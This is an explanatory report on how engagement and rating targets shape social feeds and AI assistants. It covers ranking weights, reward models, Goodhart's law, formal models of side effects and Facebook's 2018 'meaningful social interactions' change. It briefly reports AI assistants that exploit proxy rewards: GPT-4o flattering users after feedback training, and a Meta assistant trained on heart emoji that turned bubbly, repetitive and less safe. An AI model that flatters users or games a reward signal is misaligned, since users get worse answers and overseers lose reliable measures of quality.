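# Optimisation targets for AI products and their effects on privacy and public discourse

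## How an optimisation target enters an AI product

An optimisation target is the quantity that a company tries to increase when it ranks content, trains a model or chooses which version of a product to release. Social media companies have long used engagement, the industry's term for counts of what people do on screen, such as clicks, likes, replies and minutes spent. Companies that run chatbots and other AI assistants also track how users rate the answers and how many return the next day. Machine learning connects the target to the product. A feed ranks posts by the engagement a model predicts for them, and developers can train an assistant on users' ratings.

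An optimisation target's side effects are the consequences it does not count. For example, a feed that a company tunes to get more replies may spread false stories or worsen people's view of their political opponents, and the tuning requires detailed records of what each person did. This report covers loss of privacy, misinformation and weaker social cohesion.

### Four places where a target acts

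When a platform is said to "maximise engagement", thephrase can refer to several different decisions. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) separated them in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, after a workshop with people from seven large platforms. A company has goals for the whole business, such as revenue or the number of people who use the product each day. It has launch metrics, which decide whether a change goes out to everyone. It measures these with an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of the product, usually for a week or two, and compares what they do. It also has a formula that orders the posts in each person's feed. Products built on a language model have one more place for a target, the reward signal, which is the score that training pushes the model to increase.

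| Where the target acts | What the company raises | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | A figure for the whole business | Daily active users, revenue |
| Launch metric | The difference between two versions in an A/B test | Change in clicks or in daily users |
| Ranking formula | A score for each post and each reader | Weighted sum of predicted likes, replies and shares |
| Reward signal | A score for each answer a model writes in training | Predicted approval by raters or users |

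A company's main goal shapes the targets set at lower levels, but it often changes along the way. According to *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), platform leaders care most about long-run retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, and would give up a good deal of engagement to get more of it. Yet teams often receive short-term engagement targets, mainly because engagement is easier to measure. A company that notices the mismatch may change its ranking formula. In 2012, YouTube began ranking by both clicks and watch time instead of clicks alone. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run.

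Sometimes one level is linked to the next only by a correlation. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) evaluates changes to Pinterest's ranking partly by "successful sessions", a measure chosen because it correlates with weekly active users. The signals used to train the ranking were one step further removed from that goal.

The length of a test can reverse its result. Cunningham and colleagues describe a random group of Facebook users whose feed had fewer quality checks, such as penalties for clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed. After two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison group.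 A two-week launch test would have led both companies to choose against their own long-run goal.

### The ranking formula

At the core of most large feeds is a weighted sum:

**score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)**

For each reader and each post, a model estimates how likely the reader is to like the post, reply to it, share it and so on. It bases these estimates largely on how the reader responded to similar posts and how other people responded to this one. The company chooses how much weight each estimate gets, and often adds hundreds of other terms and adjustments.

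In an invented example, post A has a 5% chance of a like and a 10% chance of a reply, while post B has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. With both weights at 1, A scores 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 and B scores 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21, so B ranks first. If the company raises the weight on replies to 15, A scores 0.05 + 1.50 = 1.55 and B scores 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35, so A ranks first, although the posts and the reader haven't changed. The order flips once a reply counts for more than about 1.7 likes, and an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. Facebook made a reweighting of this general kind in 2018, under the name "meaningful social interactions".

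X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the formula it uses to rank posts. In 2023 CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, had read the code as counting a like as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets. The 2026 code predicts fifteen actions, according to the trade site PPC Land, and gives negative weights to unwelcome ones, such as blocking an author or reporting a post. X added its working weights on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a post's link then counted 40 times as much as a like. The weights change over time. By December the X user Peter Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, put a copied link at 20 points and a like at 0.708, a ratio of about 28.

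The formula multiplies each action's weight by its probability, so an action with a large weight can still have little influence if it is unlikely. If a reader is forty times more likely to like a post than to copy its link, copying the link needs forty times the weight of a like for the two terms to be equal.

It is also unclear which weights would best serve retention. Experiments would have to run for a long time and could cover only a few of the possible combinations of weights. Ordinary usage data are plentiful, but users differ in ways that the data do not record, and those differences bias the estimates. Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to solve this problem.

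### How ratings become a reward

A language model writes text, whereas a feed selects among existing posts, so a target in the model's training changes the content as well as the selection.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a number. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, set out a common version, which Meta used for its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. If the two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, then

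**probability that a rater prefers answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))**

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that a rater is equally likely to prefer either one, while a lead of two points means about an 88% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices. The language model then writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers commonly combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the considerations, and explains that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

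The ratings can also come from ordinary users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's assistant partly on the heart emoji that users can attach to an answer. They wanted a signal that correlated with retention, and their choice shows a company goal influencing what a model writes. A ten-percentage-point higher share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The team therefore built a reward model to predict hearts and gave it a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

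In a live A/B test, the lighter weight on hearts raised their rate by 9.7% and the heavier one by 28%. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight increased, and safety scores fell in both versions. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to GPT-4o's training and within days withdrew an update that had made the model flatter its users.

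### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Hearts stand in for retention, and retention stands in for something else again. A proxy is a measurable quantity that a company uses in place of one that is harder to measure. It helps to keep four things apart:

- Engagement is an action on a particular item, such as a click or a reply.
- Retention is the user's return after a day, a week or a month.
- Satisfaction is what users report when someone asks them about the product.
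- Benefit is whether the person ends up better off, for instance better informed or less depressed. No server log records it.

Engagement and retention can move in different directions. Cunningham observes that clickbait and scams attract engagement but tend to drive people away over time, so a company that cares about retention has its own reason to suppress them. Abuse, nudity and hyper-partisan politics are a harder case because they often raise both engagement and retention, so a company could have excellent retention without doing its users any good.

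The mental health chatbot Ash, made by the company Slingshot AI, shows how developers choose a proxy. *SAGE* (2026), a paper by its developers, compares versions of the chatbot's instructions mainly by the share of users who return the next day. The PHQ-9 depression questionnaire is a clinical measure, but users have to fill it in and many drop out, whereas the system logs returns automatically. The developers defend their choice on the grounds that Ash users who engage more also improve more on the questionnaire. They also exclude any version that does worse on tests of safety or sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at their expense. The correlation between engagement and improvement gives the choice some support, but people who are getting better may find it easier to keep using an app, and the correlation may not hold once developers select versions that bring more people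 back.

That last worry is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that tracks a goal well tends to stop doing so once people make it the target. Ordinary answers that earn a heart may well be better than those that don't, but when training selects answers because they earn hearts, many will earn them for reasons other than quality. Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly, and Han and colleagues found that a model trained too strongly to earn hearts produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

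People who write posts also adapt to a target. X has introduced labels for posts that push readers to reply, and its code describes a rule that gives such posts no credit for predicted replies, although Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force.

Engagement is also a weak proxy because it records first impressions. Cunningham compares it to a market where buyers judge apples only by their looks and get fruit that looks good but tastes bland. The first impression is most of what matters for a joke or a photograph, but it is harder to tell whether a news story is true when clicking on it.

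### Revealed and stated preference

The case for engagement as a target rests on the idea that people's actions show what they want. Economists call preferences inferred from actions revealed preferences, and those people report when asked stated preferences. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of 806 Twitter users, they collected the first ten posts in the user's ranked feed and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed, then asked whether the user wanted to see more posts like each one.

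What people say they want to see can differ widely from what they engage with. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants configured feeds around values they wanted to see, and the resulting order did not correlate with the engagement ranking. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed would put first. In Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Ziv Epstein, who led a study of X users' values, says the industry optimises for engagement because it is easy to measure.

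Platform engineers often reply that engagement already shows what users prefer, and that judging quality for them is paternalistic. The preferences users state in surveys are also a proxy for benefit, with different errors from engagement. Cunningham and colleagues found that answers change with the wording and that people give most posts a four or a five out of five. Former Facebook employees have also said that the company settled on asking whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

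### How researchers measure the side effects

Because loss of privacy has no agreed scale, researchers and regulators establish what a company collects, how long it keeps the data, who else receives them, and whether users knew and agreed. The ranking formula creates a demand for data, since a person's past actions are among the best predictors of their next one. X's description of its code, *x algorithm*, lists a user's followed topics, IP address, mutual follows and posts already shown to them among the inputs to the feed. Nie and colleagues drew training data for Meta's chat characters from millions of logged interactions, after filtering them for privacy and safety.

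The common measure of misinformation is exposure, which is the share of viewed posts that fact-checkers have rated false or that come from sources with a poor record. Companies also survey users. Meta, for example, has asked whether they came across misinformation, bullying and other problems in the previous seven days. Such surveys pick up experiences that automatic classifiers miss, but people cannot report a falsehood they did not recognise. None of these figures measures how many people believed what they saw.

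Researchers usually study social cohesion by measuring affective polarisation, the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and their warmth towards the other. The standard instrument is the feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate each side from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the opposing party 25 has a gap of 55 points. If the average gap is 55 in an experiment's comparison group and 53 in the group given a different feed, that feed has reduced polarisation by two points.

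Because studies use different scales, researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If thermometer gaps have a standard deviation of 20 points, a two-point change is 0.1 SD. Milli and colleagues found that posts in Twitter's ranked feed expressed 0.24 SD more hostility towards political opponents than posts in the chronological feed. This figure describes the posts rather than people's lasting attitudes, which change much less. Cunningham and colleagues put the typical effect of ranking changes on well-being, polarisation and similar outcomes below 0.05 SD after one to six months, or less than one point on the thermometer in this example.

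Effects that small are hard to detect. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding an effect of 0.05 SD, compared with about 270 for an effect of 0.24 SD. An average can also hide a concentrated harm, since a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Experiments that vary the feeds of individual users also do not measure how publishers change what they produce when a platform changes its ranking for everyone.

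## Formal models of why engagement targets have side effects

Experiments can measure a side effect, but they don't always explain why it arises or when it would disappear. Formal models start from a few assumptions about users and a platform, then derive what happens as the platform increases the metric it targets. The side effects have a different cause in each of the three models below, none of which assumes that the company intends harm. The causes are a target that leaves out something people value, users who act against their own considered wishes, and a ranking in which one user's shares change what everyone else sees.

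### A target that omits something people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a designer who cares about several features of the world but gives an AI system a target covering only some of them. The features compete for a limited resource, so beyond a certain point the system can raise one only by lowering another.

Their main example is a recommender system with four features: advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The total value is their sum. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, which the model expresses as a cap on the sum of the squares:

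**total value = A + B + C + D, where A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100**

Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers tell the system to increase only A + B. They start from a chronological or random feed, which has plenty of diversity and well-being.

The table gives invented figures that follow this formula. A and B rise together, C and D fall together, and no feature can go below zero.

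| Stage | A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Target, A + B | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balance | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further on | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Target at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the total rises with the target, because revenue and engagement quality are so low that small gains in them outweigh the losses in diversity and well-being. Past the balance point, the losses outweigh the gains. A company that tracked only the target would still see improvement at every step, including the last, in which the target gains 0.14 while the total loses 1.86.

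Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimisation settles down, every feature omitted from the target ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise something the target counts. That may be tolerable if the minimum is not too bad. The total value can fall without limit only if two conditions hold. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each feature adds less value, or takes more resources to raise, the more of it there is. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall very low. In the table, the damage stops at 14.14 because features cannot fall below zero.

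The result depends on a trade-off between the features the target counts and those it omits. If the system could keep diversity and well-being at their starting levels, every gain in the target would raise total value. The designer can also keep revising the target so that it always contains the features where a small increase would currently help most. In the table, that means dropping A + B as the target once all four features reach 5. Revision works reliably only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to react.

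Companies do revise their targets, as YouTube did when it added watch time to clicks, so a theorem about a target that never changes describes a worse case than the usual one. The theorem also doesn't show how close a real product is to its turning point. But revising a target is harder in practice than in the model, where the designer can see all four features. A company that left out well-being because it couldn't measure it may not notice when well-being declines. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the model among work on a different remedy, limiting how hard a system optimises a flawed target.

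### When longer use means less self-control

A company that aims only to benefit its users can still fail if it infers what benefits them from their behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to the host of a party. A guest who has emptied a bowl of crisps may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl. A host who refills it because the guest ate so much could make the guest worse off.

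The model divides each user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and treats the considered self's preferences as the user's real ones. Four quantities describe what happens as the user scrolls:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the considered self while its interest lasts.
- *W* is what the user could have gained by doing something else in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the considered self is still interested.
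- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which then moves straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, the considered self gets something out of the content. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. Then the considered self has had enough, but the impulsive self may hold on for a while, on average for p/(1 − p) more items. These bring no value and cost W each. Adding the two phases gives

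**expected items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

**expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)**

A higher q or p makes the session longer. If v is greater than W, a higher q also makes the user better off, but a higher p alone makes the user worse off. The next table again uses invented figures, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Version of the feed | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
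|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds considered interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |

Both new versions lengthen the average session from five items to eight. An A/B test that measured session length would rate them equally, although one raises the user's benefit by 60% and the other cuts it by 60%. More session-length data would not distinguish them, because the average is the same for both.

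If the company keeps raising p, the session reaches ten items at p = 0.83, where the net benefit is zero. If p rises any further, the user expects a net loss from visiting and stays away, so the company sees usage climb steadily until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that whenever moreishness is the only thing that changes, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit.

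Moreish content is not always bad, since a gripping video may also be a better one. Suppose that in the example v rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The user's benefit then peaks at 6.5, when p is about 0.55 and a session runs to about six items. Session length keeps rising until it peaks at between 14 and 15 items, by which point the benefit has fallen back to zero. Engagement with this kind of content is therefore a good guide to benefit only up to about six items per session, after which longer sessions mean less benefit.

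Engagement can also be a misleading measure even when users keep their self-control. A long series of instructional videos may keep people watching because it takes longer to give them what one short video could have. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that whenever the content with the longest sessions differs from the content that is best for users, it is either more moreish or padded in this way, so that interest lasts longer but each item is worth less. Where no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result.

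The model's result depends mainly on the assumption that the two selves conflict. Without that conflict, and with the value of each item held constant, longer sessions do mean happier users, which is the revealed-preference argument for engagement. Whether the considered self's preferences should take priority is a matter of judgement. Someone who regards an evening of silly videos as a pleasure in its own right would count some of the second phase as a benefit.

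A company needs evidence beyond session length to tell these cases apart. It can ask users how much time they meant to spend and compare their answers with the time they spent. It can also suggest a break. People who are still interested will mostly continue, while people who were staying only on impulse will often leave.

### How sharing changes what everyone sees

The side effects on misinformation and polarisation involve more than one user at a time. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*, modelled the loop in which people's reactions to posts set the ranking, and the ranking affects what other people read. It works as follows:

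1. Readers want to know about something uncertain, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each has a rough prior view, and each post makes a claim. Views and claims both follow a bell curve centred on the truth, so most of them lie close to it.
2. Before clicking, a reader can tell only which side a post is on. Most readers prefer their own side, and all of them are more likely to click on posts near the top.
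3. After clicking, the reader sees how far the post goes, and may like or share it if it is close to their own view. Readers with more extreme views are more likely to do so.
4. A click adds 1 to the post's popularity, and a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η. The platform ranks posts by popularity, and the next reader sees the new order.

The Greek letter η (eta) is the platform's choice. It is the weight on likes and shares relative to clicks, much like the weights in the ranking formula of a real feed. If μ(y) is the number of likes and shares per click that a post at position y can expect, its popularity before any effect of ranking is proportional to

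**1 + η × μ(y)**

When η is zero, this is the same for every post. Clicks are then distributed in the same way as the posts, most of which are near the truth. When η rises, posts that attract more likes and shares than average move up the ranking. Moderate readers are numerous but rarely share, so μ(y) is low in the middle and has a peak on either side. Clicks therefore move away from the truth in both directions.

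Readers tend to click on posts from their own side, so what left-leaning people read becomes, on average, more different from what right-leaning people read. Total engagement also rises, because more readers see posts they are willing to share.

Germano and his co-authors measure misinformation as the average distance between the truth and the posts people read, and polarisation as the distance between what the two sides read. In their simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8. Their proof uses the approximation that a post's average rank improves linearly with its popularity. Simulations support this approximation, but an exact result is known only for two posts.

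In the model, personalising each side's ranking by giving less weight to the other side's clicks increases both engagement and polarisation. Misinformation hardly changes, because readers mostly swap posts from the other side for equally extreme posts from their own.

### A small example of the loop

A simple model has three posts, an accurate one at position 0 and two extreme ones at −2 and +2. Of every 100 people who click on any of them, 60 have moderate views, 20 agree with the post at −2 and 20 agree with the post at +2. Moderates share 5% of the posts they agree with, and people at the extremes share 60%. The accurate post gets 60 × 0.05 = 3 shares per 100 clicks, while each extreme post gets 20 × 0.60 = 12.

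In the first round each post receives 100 clicks. If a share has a weight of 20, the accurate post scores 100 + 20 × 3 = 160 and each extreme post scores 100 + 20 × 12 = 340, so the extreme posts take the top two places. Suppose the three places on the page draw 140, 100 and 60 clicks, and tied posts take turns. In the second round each extreme post gets 120 clicks and the accurate post gets 60. Each extreme post now has a running score of 748, compared with 256 for the accurate post. The gap has grown from 180 to 492, and the accurate post cannot catch up.

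The last column of the table changes one assumption. Everyone now shares 20% of the posts they agree with, whatever their views.

| | No weight on shares | Weight of 20, extreme readers share more | Weight of 20, everyone shares equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares per 100 clicks, accurate post | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Shares per 100 clicks, each extreme post | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Score after round one, accurate post | 100 | 160 | 340 |
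| Score after round one, each extreme post | 100 | 340 | 180 |
| Clicks in round two, accurate post | 100 | 60 | 140 |
| Clicks in round two, each extreme post | 100 | 120 | 80 |
| Average distance from the truth in round two | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.07 |

With equal sharing, the same weight moves the accurate post, which it previously ranked low, to the top, because moderates are the largest group and their shares now count. In the full model, raising η from 0 to 100 with equal sharing also reduced misinformation from 2.4 to 1.7 and polarisation from 1.8 to 1.3, while engagement still rose. The harmful result therefore depends on extreme readers sharing more than moderate ones.

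Good evidence supports that assumption in politics. Germano and colleagues cite data on more than 10 million American Facebook users showing that shares of political and other serious news cluster at the two ideological extremes. Shares of sport, entertainment and travel stories show no such pattern. By this account, giving shares a heavy weight does harm in political news but may help people with other choices, such as finding a good restaurant.

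The model also assumes that the truth lies near the midpoint between the two sides. If the truth is far from the midpoint, many of the people close to it hold strong views and share often, so weighting shares more heavily can spread accurate claims faster. The measure of misinformation has the same assumption, since it counts any distance from the truth as error and doesn't distinguish a false story from a one-sided one.

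### The survey test of Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook began to give shares and reactions more weight relative to clicks, which amounts to raising η. Germano and colleagues used surveys from Italy and the United States to examine whether political views became more extreme afterwards. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change among people more exposed to Facebook with the change among people less exposed.

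The Italian data come from the polling company Ipsos and cover 26,558 people between June 2017 and June 2018. The exposed group was people who used the internet as a main source for forming political opinions. Before the change, 36% of respondents placed themselves outside the moderate centre. Afterwards, that share rose by about 5 percentage points (0.1 standard deviations) in the exposed group relative to everyone else. The two groups had moved in parallel before January, and a clear difference appeared only from the third month after the change.

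Affective polarisation also rose, in a smaller sample of 14,837. The surveys had no feeling thermometer, so the measure is based on how likely people said they were to vote for each party. The paper's text gives the rise as 0.9 SD, but the figures in its results table give about 0.12 SD (an estimate of 0.067 divided by a standard deviation of 0.57).

In six Pew Research Center surveys of Americans between 2016 and 2019, with 11,234 responses, the share of Facebook users who called themselves very liberal or very conservative rose by 4 to 7 percentage points relative to people who used other social media. The overall share before the change was 19%.

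These results fit the model's prediction about polarisation, but they are weak evidence that the ranking was the cause:

- The Italian survey did not ask about Facebook. About 60% of Italians used it at the time, so internet use is a rough stand-in.
- Italy held a general election in March 2018, and a campaign may affect internet users differently from others. The results did hold when the researchers left out January to March.
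- The American surveys were few and irregular, which makes it hard to check whether the two groups had been moving in parallel. Without the 2016 surveys the estimate stayed near 7 points but was no longer significant at the usual 5% level.
- People choose whether to use Facebook. If moderates left after 2018, the remaining users would look more extreme although nobody had changed their mind.
- Facebook's change also made feeds more personal, so the surveys cannot isolate the weight on shares. They did not measure misinformation at all.

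The estimates are also at least twice as large as the typical effects Cunningham and colleagues reported. Germano and colleagues suggest that experiments find smaller effects because they are short and change only some users' feeds. That explanation is reasonable, but confounding would also produce larger estimates.

### Whether competition or retention corrects the target

The natural objection to these models is that a company that makes its users worse off will lose them. People can switch to a rival or put the phone away, so a company that wants to keep them for years has a reason to care about what they get out of the product. The long-run tests at Facebook and YouTube also suggest this.

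The model by Kleinberg and colleagues gives this argument some support. Suppose 100 people use the original feed from the earlier table. Half of them have something better to do with their time, so W is 1.5 for them and 1 for the rest. With the original feed, everyone visits and sees five items, for a total of 500. With the more moreish feed, the people with better alternatives would lose by visiting, so they stop. The other 50 see eight items each, for a total of 400. A company that looked only at the sessions of people who still visited would see a rise from five items to eight. A company that counted active users or total use would see a fall and drop the change.

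Competition also acts through W, since a better rival raises it. With v = 2 and q = 0.8, a user with W = 1 will tolerate sessions of up to ten items, while a user with W = 1.25 will tolerate at most eight. A company that pushes session length to this limit leaves its users exactly as well off as they would be elsewhere, so they gain whenever the alternatives improve.

How far this holds depends on the available alternatives. None of the three models includes a second platform, and if rival feeds are just as moreish, switching helps little. Retention also falls only when a loss is big enough to make someone leave. If all 100 people in the example had W = 1, nobody would leave and total use would rise from 500 items to 800, but each person's benefit would fall from 5 to 2.

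The argument also depends on users judging correctly whether a visit is worth it. Kleinberg and colleagues assume they do and leave out habit formation, which they acknowledge may play a major role in overuse. Retention figures don't distinguish people who return out of habit from those who are glad to return.

Market pressure is weakest when the harm falls on people other than the user. In the model by Germano and colleagues, a reader who shares an extreme post may enjoy doing so and has no reason to leave. Sharing it harms everyone who then sees that post ranked higher and the accurate one ranked lower. Economists call this an externality, and some analyse privacy in a similar way, because one person's data can reveal facts about others. A company that served each user's own wishes perfectly would still have no reason to consider these harms.

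If advertisers dislike appearing next to falsehoods and hostility, Germano and colleagues expect their pressure to lower the most profitable weight on shares, but not to the least harmful level as long as engagement is worth something to the company. They propose a tax on each like or share, which would make a heavy weight less profitable without requiring anyone to decide which posts are true. In their model, such a tax makes sense for political news, where extreme users share the most. But where everyone shares equally often, it would discourage a weighting that helps readers find accurate posts.

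## Internal company records of changed ranking targets

Facebook's internal tests and memos give more direct evidence about its ranking than surveys taken after the 2018 change, which could not isolate the effect of the new weights. Many of these records are now public. Lawyers for Frances Haugen, a Facebook whistleblower, gave Congress a large set in 2021, and trials in 2025 and 2026 made more public. Less is known publicly about YouTube's 2012 move from views to watch time, and most of that information comes from YouTube itself.

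### Why Facebook changed its target

Facebook had earlier tried to increase the time people spent on it. In emails from 2014 and 2015, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set goals of raising that time by double-digit percentages, as Aletihad (2026) reports from a trial in Los Angeles. The 2015 goal was 12%. According to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg has his day in court* (2026), he told the court that the company no longer gives teams goals for time spent because he doesn't think that is the best approach.

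In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed's new goal was to help people interact more with friends and family. He cited research that watching videos and reading passively did less for well-being than contact with other people, and he expected time on Facebook to fall. Hagey and Horwitz found a second motive in internal memos and training videos (*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, 2021). Comments, likes and reshares (posts that users pass on to others) had fallen through 2017. People had also been writing fewer posts for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that Facebook's teams never really worked out why the numbers had dropped.

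Concern for users and business interest are compatible motives. An employee in one training video spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Zuckerberg also said publicly that the ranking change should help the business in the long run. But he told users to expect some measures of engagement to go down, while the internal aim was to increase comments, reactions and original posts.

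### How Facebook set the weights

Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports, from an internal note of December 2017, that staff had little more than a month to build the first version. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. The answers depended more on who was interacting than on what they did.

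The team also ran experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post. The scale therefore partly measured what kept people posting, which is different from what they found meaningful. Metz gives these points for the first half of 2018:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare with no added text | 5 |
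| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The two accounts largely agree, except that Hagey and Horwitz put a reply to an event at 30 points. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A comment was significant if it had at least five different words or similar units of text, whatever its tone. Ten such comments in a quarrel between strangers would earn 10 × 30 × 0.3 = 90 points, the same as 90 likes from friends if the multiplier for friends was 1.

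Facebook gave a plain reshare five times the weight of a like, even though many users in the surveys placed a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as a matter between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the surveys appeared not to cover the content of posts and comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that significant internal and external research had gone into the measure, and that the company had tested three strengths of the measure on some users before launch. She added that MSI was no "sea change", since the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares.

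### What happened to Facebook's own metrics

The change worked by the measures Facebook cared about most. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018 it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users, while time on the platform declined. According to a November 2019 research note described by Metz, MSI also raised revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds. Both findings about time may be right, because people also use parts of Facebook outside the feed.

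The gains were uneven and didn't last. In April 2018 the company found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it had chosen a mixture of MSI and recommended video for 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many thought the quality of their feeds had dropped. According to one memo, the emphasis on close friends did help, because users found their friends' posts more meaningful and those posts were also more trustworthy. The problems came mainly from the weight given to comments and reshares, which also applied to news and politics.

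### Anger, publishers and political parties

In autumn 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that its ranking rewarded divisive material. He cited a BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and articles on animals and self-care did much less well. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year.

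In November 2018, Facebook's researchers checked the complaint in a memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?" They found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same pattern held at 13 other popular publishers and sites. The memo concluded that the incentives did not appear to match Facebook's mission and compared the feed to fast food. The finding is a correlation, so negative comments may draw people in, or a shocking story may produce both the clicks and the angry comments.

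Political parties described a similar incentive. Two Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team said it had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the new ranking. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own estimates, and a party has a reason to blame Facebook for its nastier posts. But parties in several countries gave similar accounts, and the Polish team's account was unflattering to itself.

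In other memos, researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*, an extract from a Washington Post story, reports that data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. The Post's headline can mislead, as Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argues, because Facebook gave five points to every reaction emoji, including "love" and "haha", not just anger.

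Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that the company had an integrity team to find and reduce such problems. Among Republican critics, Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, called the talk of a healthier platform a cover for reducing the reach of conservative videos.

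### The later changes for civic and health posts

The integrity team focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI". When Facebook decided whether to show someone a post, it also counted the comments and shares it expected from other people further down a chain of reshares. A post that was likely to spread could therefore rank high even for a reader who had little interest in it.

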